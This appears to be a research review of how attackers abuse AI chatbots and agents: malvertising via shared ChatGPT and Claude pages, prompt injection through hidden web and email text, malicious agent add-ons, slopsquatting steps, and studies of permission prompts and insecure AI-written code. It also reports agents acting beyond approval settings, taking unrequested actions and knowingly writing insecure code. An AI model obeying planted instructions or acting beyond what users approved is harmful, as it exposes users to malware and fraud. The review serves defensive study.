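ChatGPT probably wrote the text, but the attacker chose the command. The best evidence comes from a very similar campaign described in Kaspersky's *Infostealer has entered the chat* (2025). Criminals bought adverts that led to a shared ChatGPT conversation disguised as a guide to installing Atlas, OpenAI's web browser. Kaspersky says the criminals used carefully written prompts to make ChatGPT produce the guide, then removed the earlier part of the conversation. Visitors saw ChatGPT recommending a command, without the request that had led to it.

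Engadget's *Hackers tricked ChatGPT, Grok and Google into helping them install malware* gives much the same explanation for the disk-space conversations. Semon told IT Brew that the attacker might instead get the chatbot to display text from an outside file, so that the text looks like the chatbot's own answer. Neither Huntress nor Kaspersky reproduces the prompts, so the exact method is uncertain.

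On either account, the command led to a server that the attacker controlled, which a model would have been unlikely to recommend without the attacker's prompting. Someone who opened ChatGPT and asked how to free disk space would very likely have received ordinary advice.

The user in the disk-space case never asked the model anything, but doing so could have helped. When Kaspersky gave ChatGPT the Atlas instructions and asked whether to follow them, ChatGPT replied that it wasn't safe. The same check would take any user a minute, but they would make it only if they already doubted the page.

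### How the method spread in 2026

In April 2026 a group began buying Google adverts aimed at people looking for AI coding tools. Developers make good targets because they routinely install software by pasting commands. Trend Micro's *Threat Actors Abuse claude.ai Shared Chat for ClickFix Malvertising Campaign* follows the group to mid-June. At first the adverts led to fake download pages on a free hosting service. From 6 May they led to shared conversations on the website of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, some of which were presented as coming from "Apple Support".

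Trend Micro's counts for the six waves add up to 2,530 visits, 626 of them to Claude conversations. It writes of more than 2,000 "victims" but doesn't say how many visitors ran the command.

Other attackers didn't use a conversation. Maharaj describes a page from May 2026 that used ChatGPT's ability to display web designs to show a fake notice. The notice said that ChatGPT was unavailable because of high traffic and had a button to download the desktop app. The button led to a copy of OpenAI's download page on another site, which supplied malware. Because the victim runs a downloaded file, some of the checks that a pasted command avoids may apply again, but there is no strange command to make a cautious person hesitate. *Malware campaign abusing ChatGPT shared links detected*, a 2026 public warning from Azerbaijan's national cybersecurity service, describes the same fake outage.

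In July a similar page appeared on Claude's website as an "artifact", a small document or app that users can publish. People who searched Bing for the Claude desktop app found what looked like a download page. Huntress' *The AI Attack Surface* reports that the campaign hit more than 29 organisations.

In the most elaborate version, victims talked to a chatbot that the attackers had configured. *Attackers Combine ChatGPT Feature Abuse With ClickFix to Deliver RAT* (Palmer, 2026) describes this custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that any user can set up with their own instructions. The attackers named it "Plus 5.6" and bought adverts aimed at people searching for ChatGPT. They set it up to show visitors a message that the service was short of capacity, with a link to a "backup domain". That site displayed a fake human test with instructions to paste a command, which installed software that could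 record victims through their computer's camera and microphone. Huntress, which discovered the campaign, counted at least 40 infections.

The companies generally removed what researchers reported. Anthropic disabled the shared conversations, banned the accounts behind them, and took down the July artifact. OpenAI had removed "Plus 5.6" by 25 September. But the outside website behind the artifact kept causing infections into August, and researchers soon found another custom GPT from the September campaign. Attackers can replace a removed page in minutes, and defenders then have to find the new one.

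Stopping the attacks at the advertising stage is more promising, since most of these campaigns depended on adverts and advertisers have to pay and identify themselves. Google's checks have not been enough so far. 404 Media reports that a malicious advert for Claude plugins came from an advertiser whose identity Google had verified with legal documents. Google removed the advert and suspended the account after someone reported it. In the December case, Engadget found that the ChatGPT link stayed in Google's results for at least half a day after Huntress published its warning.

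Labels on the pages didn't prevent the infections either. The ChatGPT conversation that Kaspersky examined had a label above it saying it was a copy of a chat with an anonymous user. Claude artifacts carry the notice "Content is user-generated and unverified." Both labels are accurate, but readers have to work out what they imply about the command further down. Semon wants a notice with an explicit instruction not to run commands or download anything from a shared conversation. Apple has added a warning to the Mac's terminal itself, which a later section covers.

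### When the assistant passes on planted material

In most of these campaigns, the victim read a page that an attacker had made to look like a chatbot's answer. An attacker can also plant material where the user's own assistant will find it. The user then asks a question and gets the attacker's answer, without seeing a suspicious link or shared page. There is less published evidence for this method, and much of it comes from researchers attacking their own test systems.

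The clearest example is prompt injection through hidden text. In 2025 the security company CloudSEK hid text in a web page and showed that an AI summary of the page could repeat ClickFix instructions, which trick people into running malicious commands. Mozilla's 0din programme, which pays people to find flaws in AI systems, published a similar demonstration with Google's Gemini that year. Gemini's summary of an email ended with a false warning that the user's password was compromised, along with a phone number to call. Google said at the time that it had seen no real attacks of that kind. These experiments show that a model will sometimes repeat planted text, but nobody in them was tricked into acting on it.

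Chatbots can give out wrong login addresses without an attacker's involvement. In 2025 Netcraft, a company that tracks online fraud, asked a model from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 well-known brands. Of the 97 domains in its answers, 28 were unregistered or inactive and 5 belonged to unrelated businesses, so about a third were wrong. The model is now old, so its error rate is weak evidence about current models. An unregistered domain becomes dangerous if a criminal buys it and puts up a fake login page. Slopsquatting, which a later section covers, exploits invented software names in the same way. Netcraft's researchers also asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, for the login page of the bank Wells Fargo, and the first result was a live phishing page that a criminal had set up.

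Criminals now prepare material for AI search. On 24 April 2026, within hours of the Chinese company DeepSeek previewing its V4 model, someone set up a fake DeepSeek project on GitHub containing malware. Microsoft found that it included a file written specifically for AI-assisted search engines. The first known victim downloaded the malware about four hours later. Four days after the launch, the fake project ranked above DeepSeek's official page in one Bing search. Microsoft lists AI-assisted search among the ways people found the project but doesn't trace any particular victim to it, and the ordinary search rankings alone could explain the downloads. Maharaj mentions a separate campaign, also documented by Microsoft, in which attackers manipulated chatbots' software recommendations to spread cryptocurrency-mining malware.

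Attackers can also target AI agents, which act for their users. Trend Micro found hundreds of malicious add-ons for one such agent, OpenClaw. The add-ons contained instructions meant to get the agent to install the AMOS malware. These were real attacks, and they tried to deceive the agent before the user.

In August 2025 the *Washington Post* reported on a man who called a false support number for a cruise company, which he had found in the AI-written summary at the top of Google's results. The person who answered posed as a company employee and took his card details, and fraudulent charges followed. Fraudsters plant such numbers by posting them beside a company's name on many websites, where search engines and models pick them up. Antivirus software and terminal warnings can't prevent this because the victim gives the information away by phone.

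## Do people stop a dangerous command when an AI agent asks for permission?

An agent may try to run a harmful command because it made a mistake or because an attacker planted instructions in something it read. Many agents ask the user for approval first, but this safeguard works only when people refuse dangerous commands. In an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, about six in seven testers approved a clearly dangerous command.

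### What a permission prompt shows

A typical permission prompt shows the command the agent wants to run. The user can refuse it, allow it once, or allow it along with similar commands in future. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found this kind of approval in 15 of the 21 agent products they examined. They add that a single request, such as reorganising an app's login code, can set off dozens of prompts.

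The permission prompt shows the text of a command but not its effects, which can vary widely for the same text. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of `make clean && make`, which programmers use to delete the files left over from the last build and then build the program again. The command follows instructions in a project file called a Makefile. Depending on those instructions, it can delete only the leftover files, or it can delete the source code and the record of all its earlier versions.

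Even a simple action can be hard to recognise in a permission prompt. Zhong and colleagues reproduce a prompt that Codex displayed after it was asked to replace one word in a file. The prompt showed a one-line script that checked whether the file existed, edited it and then searched it for the old and new words. One option was to tell Codex to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that overwrites a file with an edited version. Someone who chose that option to change one word would also have approved later edits to other files.

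Users can't assume that an agent will always ask for permission. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action that came under a permission setting, and they found no way to give approval in advance. In the Claude chatbot, they chose the setting "Needs approval", but Claude still created a draft email without asking. The only stricter setting blocked the tool completely.

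### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment, for which the company hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor to take part in a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, because only the displayed text had changed.

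Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The other 910 (86.4%) approved the command. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, a feature of Claude Code in which a separate model reviews actions in place of the user. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Anthropic adds that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

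| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both would have caught only six more commands than auto mode alone and still missed 110. A later section covers automated checks as a safeguard.

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue, where people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

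Fatigue is a likely explanation for the decline, but there may be others. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to show the dangerous prompt, or how many testers had seen 50 prompts by then. People who click quickly get through more prompts, so they may have made up more of the late group, and they might have approved the same command at the start.

### How far to trust the result

The study had more than a thousand testers, so chance is unlikely to have changed the 13.6% by more than about two percentage points. Who ran the study and what the testers had to lose are bigger reasons for doubt.

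Anthropic published the result to justify a product change. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user had chosen otherwise. The company benefits if people accept the change, since users who don't have to answer prompts can leave the agent working for longer. It didn't publish the dangerous commands or say how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions. That number matters because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. But in an earlier test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, auto mode blocked only 0.4% of the harmless ones, so it probably didn't reach 89% just by blocking a lot of commands.

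In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe. He also points out that auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection. Anthropic concedes that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. The experiment compares auto mode with the testers' actual behavior, which was much less careful.

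The rate in real work could be higher or lower than 13.6%. The testers had nothing of their own at risk, so some may have noticed the danger and approved the command anyway to get on with the task. People probably take more care when the files are their own family photographs. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas `make clean && make` looks routine even in the folder where it deletes the source code.

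An independent experiment suggests that low stakes don't explain everything. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised an imaginary assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or permanently deleting an old work timesheet. A group of 34 people who had to approve or deny every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and about 6% of the ones the task required. They refused far more often than Anthropic's testers, although they had nothing at risk either.

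Several differences could explain the gap. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount of money involved. Unrequested actions made up 39% of the prompts, so participants soon had reason to watch for them. The day also ended after 18 prompts, before much fatigue could set in. And an unrequested action isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, 30 of the 34 people allowed the assistant to phone the airport to confirm a flight, which would have done little harm.

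Showing people fewer prompts didn't lead them to refuse more unrequested actions in Yan's study. One group saw all 18 prompts and approved 40% of the seven unrequested actions. A second group of 44 people saw only ten prompts, including all seven unrequested actions, because a model had already approved eight of the required ones. This group approved 46% of the unrequested actions. The difference is small and may be due to chance, but approval should have fallen if people refused so rarely in Anthropic's study mainly because they saw too many pointless prompts. However, a reduction from 18 prompts to ten may be too small to matter, and neither group saw anywhere near 50 prompts.

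### What a high approval rate can show

Anthropic also reports that real users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code; its earlier figure was 93%. It takes the 97% as a sign that many users click through by reflex. But most commands are safe, so even a very careful user should approve nearly all of them.

Suppose that 10 prompts in 10,000 are dangerous. This number is invented, because Anthropic doesn't give a real one. An approval rate of 97% means that users reject 300 of the 10,000, but it doesn't tell us which 300:

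| Reviewer | Dangerous commands stopped | Harmless commands rejected | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Catches 13.6% of dangerous commands | 1 or 2 | about 299 | 97% |
| Catches all dangerous commands, rejects many harmless ones | 10 | 290 | 97% |
| Makes no mistakes | 10 | 0 | 99.9% |

The 97% approval rate among Claude Code's users is very weak evidence that people aren't reading the prompts. A perfect reviewer would approve an even larger share, and a reviewer who misses most of the dangerous commands can have the same approval rate as one who catches them all. The main evidence that people aren't reading comes from the experiment.

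If people in real work stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands, as the testers did, eight or nine of the ten dangerous commands would run. Someone who answers 100 prompts a day would answer 10,000 in 100 working days.

Most of the 300 rejections probably have little to do with danger. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reason, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% said they stepped in because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. A user who rejects a harmless command may just want the agent to do the job another way.

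Anthropic points out that users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of plans, in which Claude outlines what it intends to do. This shows that people are willing to disagree with the agent. But users could read plans and prompts with equal care and still reject far more plans, because a plan is in ordinary language, comes before the work starts, and may have many possible improvements.

### Permission in advance

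Many users have set up rules that reduce the number of prompts they see. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approves certain shell commands automatically. Anthropic puts the share with a rule that allows any shell command at 5%, and the share with rules that allow interpreters such as Python at 43%. The company considers the two kinds of rule essentially equivalent in practice, because an interpreter runs whatever program it is given. The share of users with their own rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

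62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. How carefully people read prompts makes no difference when the checks are off.

These settings also make the 97% harder to interpret, since it covers only the prompts that still appear. Users who have approved all the routine commands in advance should see a higher proportion of unusual ones, and careful users would reject more of those. The users who find prompts most annoying may have turned them off, in which case their habits hardly affect the figure.

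A rule that automatically approves an agent's actions may not reflect what the user wants. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 more. They argue that people may approve the same thing repeatedly out of habit, tiredness or deadline pressure. A product that learns from past approvals could then turn a tired user's careless approvals into a standing rule. The "don't ask again" button has a similar effect after a single click.

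### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. It started with sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model then graded each session from 0 to 10 on how serious the harm was, and again on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the harm scale, 0 meant a fully reversible change such as overwriting a scratch file, 7 meant damage on the level of deleting rows from a live database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company.

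Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode involved harm of level 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested. The comparison is valuable because these users, unlike the testers, had their own work at stake. But Anthropic didn't assign users to a mode. Manual approval was the default at the time, so people who used auto mode had chosen it, and they may have had more experience or different kinds of work.

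The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, which could produce a gap even if both modes were equally safe. As an invented example, suppose each mode had 1,000 sessions, with serious harm in six. If the safety systems flagged 95 of the manual sessions and 250 of the auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%. The real difference may still well reflect better protection. To find out, Anthropic would need to report harm as a share of all sessions, and ideally assign the mode at random.

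### Why people stop reading

In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 107 people answered questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default (some gave more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but said the requests were all similar and "after that, I stopped caring." Another said that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a faster tool.

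People also check some requests more carefully than others. In the same survey, 76.6% said they look more carefully at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. This is sensible if dangerous requests look unusual, but it doesn't help when a routine build command deletes the source code.

People's survey answers are hard to reconcile with how Anthropic's testers behaved. In the survey, 56.1% said they would never grant an agent administrator access, and 69.2% said they were less likely to approve a deletion than other requests. Yet 13.6% of the testers spotted a clearly dangerous command, and more should have if nearly half of them had been reading carefully. The two groups are different, and some testers may not have cared about a test environment. But people answering a survey are thinking about permissions rather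 than a job they are in the middle of, so their answers probably describe what they do when they remember to be careful.

Ignoring prompts can be reasonable. In Yan's experiment, people who had to approve or deny every action spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 prompts, or about eight seconds each. At that speed, if one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and the user recognises every dangerous one, each catch takes a little over two hours, which is worth spending to avoid losing a home directory. If only one in 100,000 is dangerous, each catch takes about 220 hours, and the user would do better to spend some of that time setting up backups. So it is hard to say how careless people are without knowing how common dangerous commands are.

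### Care with code and care with commands

The survey by Wu and colleagues, from August and September 2026, found little sign that developers who carefully review an agent's code are more careful about its commands. It asked how often developers approved each of seven types of action without close review. Among the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 64 (61%) often approved at least one type this way, compared with 65 of the 97 others (67%). A difference that small could easily be chance.

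The 61% sounds worse than it is because it includes developers who often skipped close review for only one of the seven types of action. Among all the developers, the share who did so for a given type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for connecting to the internet or outside tools. The answers are also self-reported, and it can be reasonable to approve a familiar, low-risk action without studying it.

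Developers who inspected diffs, which are line-by-line lists of changes to a file, were less likely to approve four of the seven types, including destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, which a permission prompt usually doesn't because the change hasn't happened yet.

Developers who knew about the dangers tended to be less careful. Among those who had heard of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The 65 developers who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported less careful approval than other developers for six of the seven types of action. The link between awareness and lax approval remained after the researchers adjusted for how often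 and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users probably hear about more incidents and also answer more prompts.

Experienced users may protect themselves by interrupting the agent instead. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that, in a study by Anthropic, these users let the agent work without approving each step but interrupted it more often. In the survey, 57% of developers said they watch an agent's output and step in when needed. This works well when an agent spends ten minutes building the wrong feature, but it is much less useful against a command that deletes a home directory, since many of the files may be gone before anyone can react.

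## Do developers catch insecure code and false package names?

Insecure code can work normally for years before anyone exploits the flaw. Developers who use an AI assistant miss many such flaws, but in the most recent experiments developers without one missed about as many. Researchers have counted the false package names that models invent, but there is very little evidence about how often developers install packages with those names.

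### How code can work and still be insecure

Suppose a website lets people change their display name. When Maria saves a new name, her browser sends the server her user number, 17, and the name she typed. The server finds user 17 and changes the name. The developer tries this, sees the new name on the page and considers the job done.

But people can edit what their browser sends. If Maria changes 17 to 18, the server changes a stranger's name. To prevent this, the server should ignore the number in the request and use its own record of who is logged in. Both versions of the code pass the developer's test, because the developer only changed their own name. To find the flaw, the developer has to send another user's number, which an honest user would never do.

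*From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) describes a session in which Google's Gemini wrote code with this flaw. The engineer noticed it immediately, but most of the others in the study caught no security flaws.

### The experiment with Codex

The best-known experiment on this question used Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people, two-thirds of them undergraduates, up to two hours for a set of programming tasks. They randomly chose 33 people to have the assistant and 14 to work without it. Everyone could search the web. On four of the five tasks in the analysis, people with the assistant wrote secure code less often:

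| Task | Secure with assistant | Secure without |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% |

The fifth task, in the language C, had mixed results.

In the database task, the assistant often wrote code that joined the user's text directly onto a database command. Someone can then type part of a command in place of a name and the database will run it, an attack called SQL injection. Among the people with the assistant, 36% wrote code that allowed this attack. For the other group, the paper's text gives 7% (one of 14 people), but its results table gives 21% (three of 14).

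On every task, people with the assistant also rated their answers as more secure, on average, than the other group did. One participant received working but insecure code for signing messages, wrote tests to check that it worked, and submitted it when it passed. Among those with the assistant, the people who trusted it most tended to be the ones with insecure answers.

This well-known result is not conclusive, because the overall difference between the groups fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056) when Perry and colleagues controlled for participants' programming experience, security classes and student status.

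### Professionals with Copilot and Gemini

For *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) hired 44 professional developers through a freelancing site. Each wrote two pieces of Java code, one without AI and one with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant running OpenAI's GPT-4o. One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server, and the other was to count the unread messages in a Gmail account with the owner's permission. The researchers told all the developers that the security of their code would be evaluated.

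None of the solutions was fully secure, with or without Copilot. For example, when setting up an encrypted connection, nobody's code checked that the certificate belonged to the right server, so an attacker could pose as that server. About as many people made each kind of mistake with Copilot as without it.

On the Gmail task, 20 of the 22 people with Copilot produced working code, compared with 10 of the 22 without it, and Copilot cut the average time from 62 minutes to 23. Copilot didn't make individual programs measurably less secure, but it doubled the number of insecure programs that worked and so could expose someone's email.

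Only seven people mentioned security in their prompts to Copilot, and five of them had copied the wording from the task. One developer told Copilot to act as a security expert, but the code it first wrote still accepted any certificate from any server. Copilot fixed this when the developer asked it to double-check.

The researchers later added a request for a security review to the end of 38 participants' conversations. Copilot then fixed 13 of 14 cases of an outdated or unspecified encryption standard, but only 42% of the missing server checks. It never mentioned three of the flaws in the Gmail code. Asking for a review is therefore worthwhile, but a review that finds no flaws doesn't show that the code is secure.

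Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, ran a larger experiment with 159 developers from the freelancing site Upwork. Each built part of a Python web application where users log in and save links, with instructions to pay attention to security. The researchers checked the working solutions for five common flaws and gave a point for each flaw that the code avoided:

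| Group | Working solutions | Average security score (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 47 of 53 | 1.81 |
| Free version of Gemini | 41 of 53 | 2.07 |
| Paid version of Gemini | 50 of 53 | 2.26 |

The groups with Gemini scored slightly higher, but the differences could be due to chance. In every group, the typical program had about three of the five flaws.

Developers with more programming experience wrote more secure code. Roughly five more years of experience raised the odds of avoiding a flaw by 43% in the paper's text, but by 23% in its table of results. Both estimates are statistically significant.

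People who reported security experience scored no better than people who reported none, averaging 1.95 points compared with 2.20. Without AI, the two groups scored almost the same. With the paid version of Gemini, those without security experience averaged 2.68 and those with it averaged 2.00. Jost and colleagues suggest that the less experienced may have relied on Gemini more directly, which would help whenever its code was better than their own. But these subgroups had only 19 and 31 people, and the overall difference may be due to chance. "Security experience" also included anyone who had taken a single course.

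Bappy and colleagues interviewed 15 engineers about security, then watched 14 of them do a coding task of their choice with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tasks didn't mention security. According to most of the paper, all 14 left security out of their first prompt, but one passage gives the number as 12. Only two caught a flaw that the task hadn't pointed out. One was the engineer with the display-name code, who had less than two years of professional experience. The other asked Gemini whether any security concerns remained, and its answer included a kind of attack that the engineer hadn't considered.

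The study had no comparison group working without AI, so it can't show whether these engineers would have done better alone. But they had just discussed security in an interview, where several described the relevant kinds of flaw, and they still didn't ask for protection against them. The low stakes may explain some of this, since one engineer who was satisfied with the output said he wouldn't have been satisfied with it in his actual job.

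### Why the newer results differ

Other early experiments had already produced mixed results. Mousavi and colleagues summarise two of them. In one, by Sandoval and colleagues, students using Codex made serious security errors at most 10% more often. In the other, by Asare and colleagues, Copilot helped only with more complex problems.

| Study | Participants | Assistant | Security with the assistant |
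|---|---|---|---|
| Sandoval and colleagues | 58 students | Codex | At most slightly worse |
| Perry and colleagues | 47, mostly students | Codex | Worse on four of five tasks |
| Asare and colleagues | 25 students and professionals | Copilot | Better on complex problems only |
| Mousavi and colleagues | 44 professionals | Copilot | No significant difference |
| Jost and colleagues | 159 freelance-site developers | Gemini | Slightly better, possibly by chance |

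The most likely explanation is that the assistants improved. SQL injection flaws became more common with Codex but rarer with Gemini, falling from 21% of programs without AI to 7% with the free version and 14% with the paid one. Insecure password storage fell from 40% to 17% and 20%, respectively. These are old, well-documented problems, so newer models have probably learned the standard solutions. Gemini made almost no difference to a less familiar flaw that lets another website send requests in a logged-in user's name. More than 90% of the programs in every group had it.

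The results may also differ because the newer studies recruited working developers, who may be better than undergraduates at judging an assistant's code. The Codex experiment had only 14 people without the assistant, so a few unusually careful ones could have created much of the gap. No one in the Copilot study wrote fully secure code, so an effect could only show up in a comparison of individual mistakes.

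The finding about confidence may have held up better. Developers recognised that their solution was insecure in 3 of 44 cases with Copilot and 8 of 44 without it, so most people in both conditions were wrong about their own code. The difference between the conditions is in the same direction as before but could be due to chance.

### Whether better models solve the problem

None of these experiments tested the newest coding agents. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) compared successive generations of models and found that the newest model in every family wrote more code that both worked and was secure than the first did. But some of the working code in every family was still insecure.

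*Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports a test of Claude Code with the model Sonnet 5.5 on 48 tasks, with five attempts at each. When the agent was told to check that its code worked, 94.2% of the programs worked and 87.1% were secure. For six tasks, all five attempts were insecure. Checking that code works doesn't reveal this kind of flaw, which was also the problem for the developer who tested the display name. Asking for security as well raised the share of secure programs to 91.2% but lowered the share that worked to 88.8%.

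Results in other tests were much worse. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) gave 450 tasks to six leading agents and found that their code usually worked but was rarely secure. The tasks in these tests are chosen to expose flaws, so neither result measures how much everyday code is insecure.

*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) studied software that people build by describing what they want and letting an agent write it. Agents sometimes identified a risk and wrote the insecure code anyway, and many left the security review to the user. These users often take little part in the technical work, so they are poorly equipped to do this review.

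### How an invented package name becomes an attack

Most programs rely on packages, which are code that other people have published. Python developers usually get theirs from a public registry called PyPI, and JavaScript developers from one called npm. Developers download a package by typing its name after a command such as `pip install`.

Models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, which researchers call package hallucination. By itself this is only a nuisance, because the install command fails with an error. It becomes dangerous when a criminal registers the name. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the word "slopsquatting" for this, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026). The attack works like this:

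1. An attacker asks models a large number of coding questions and collects the package names that don't exist.
2. The attacker publishes malware on PyPI or npm under one of those names. This takes only an email address, because the registries don't check a new package before publishing it.
3. A developer asks a model a similar question and gets the same invented name.
4. The developer runs the install command. The name now exists, so there is no error.
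5. The malware runs on the developer's computer.

The attacker doesn't have to contact the developer or tamper with the model. The method depends on models inventing the same package name repeatedly, because a name invented only once is useless to an attacker.

### How often models invent names

In 2024, Joseph Spracklen and colleagues made the first large measurement of invented package names, using 576,000 code samples from 16 models. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models mentioned did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models, which anyone can download. *PackMonitor* (2026) gives the overall figure as 19.7%, with 205,474 different invented names. People still quote that figure as if it were current. Churchill (2026) used it in an August headline, *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist*.

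Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. Invented names made up between 3.63% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.02% (GPT-5.4-mini) of package mentions, about the same as for commercial models in 2024. The biggest drop was in open models, with a rate of 4.80% for DeepSeek V3.2, the only one in this test. All five models invented 104 names in common, so an attacker who registered one could reach users of several companies' products.

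These numbers replace higher ones that Churilov first published in May:

| | First published | Corrected in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest rate | 4.62% | 3.63% |
| Highest rate | 6.10% | 5.02% |
| Names that all five models invented | 127 | 104 |

The main correction concerns Python packages whose install and import names differ. For example, a developer installs `opencv-python` but writes `import cv2` to use it. The earlier versions counted many such correct import names as inventions. They also used package lists from 2025, which lacked packages published since. For the new version, Churilov looked up every remaining name in the live registries, using two methods on two separate days, and counted it as invented only if no package by that name existed when the model wrote it.

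The corrected rates could still be somewhat too low. The prompts had been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training. The method also counts a package as real if an attacker had registered it before the test.

In Churilov's test, questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow led to invented package names about half as often as questions written by a model. *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?* (2025) also used Stack Overflow questions and found no invented packages. Developers who ask common questions may therefore see fewer false names than the averages suggest.

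Small models that run on a developer's own computer may be worse. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, gave 300 prompts to the small open model Llama 3.1 8B and let it try again if their detector flagged a package name. After the second attempt, flagged names remained in at most 10% of answers to routine requests and in 40% to 73% of answers to the prompts designed to push the model hardest to invent something. These shares of answers aren't comparable with Churilov's shares of package mentions.

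Half of the flagged names already existed on PyPI. Raj and Sahu interpret these as packages that squatters had registered or poor imitations of well-known ones, but many were probably neither. The name `pil` accounts for 36 of the 90 flags, and `import PIL` is the correct way to use a real package called Pillow. In *Slopsquatting*, Schipper (2026) looked up four of the study's names, including `tabula`, which a model may suggest for extracting tables from PDF files. That package formats text tables and had its last release in 2012, so nobody registered it to exploit a chatbot's mistake, and a developer who installs it gets the wrong software rather than malware.

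### How often people install invented packages

There is little evidence on whether developers catch false package names. No study appears to have given developers an invented package name and counted how many tried to install it, so the rate at which they follow this kind of wrong advice is unknown. The available evidence is a record of registrations, some download counts and a few individual cases.

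People seem to register few of the package names that models invent. Of the 2,282 invented names in Churilov's study, people registered 25, or 1.1%, within about six months. One of these packages carried malware and two were empty. Churilov did not inspect the other 22, and some may belong to researchers who wanted to keep attackers from using the names. As a rough illustration, suppose that models mention 100,000 packages and invent 4% of them. If people had registered 1.1% of those names, about 44 of the 4,000 false mentions would lead to a package, and the rest would produce an error. The real number could be higher, because attackers have good reason to choose the names that models repeat most.

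The models also suggested at least 23 package names that had once been used for malware, which the registries had since removed.

The best evidence that people follow such suggestions comes from a harmless test by Bar Lanyado, a researcher at Lasso Security. In early 2024 he noticed that models kept recommending a package called `huggingface-cli`, which didn't exist, so he published an empty one under that name. According to the security company Aikido, it had more than 30,000 downloads in three months, and Alibaba had copied the false install command into the instructions for one of its public projects. The number of people who downloaded it is unknown, since one person or automated system can download a package many times. Some people may have copied the command from Alibaba without asking a model.

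Download counts for real malware are even harder to interpret. The malicious npm package `unused-imports` is easy to confuse with the legitimate `eslint-plugin-unused-imports`. DZone's *Slopsquatting supply chain attack* reports that the malicious package still had 233 downloads a week in February 2026, after npm had put it under a security hold. Models may still be recommending it, or projects that added it earlier may be fetching it automatically.

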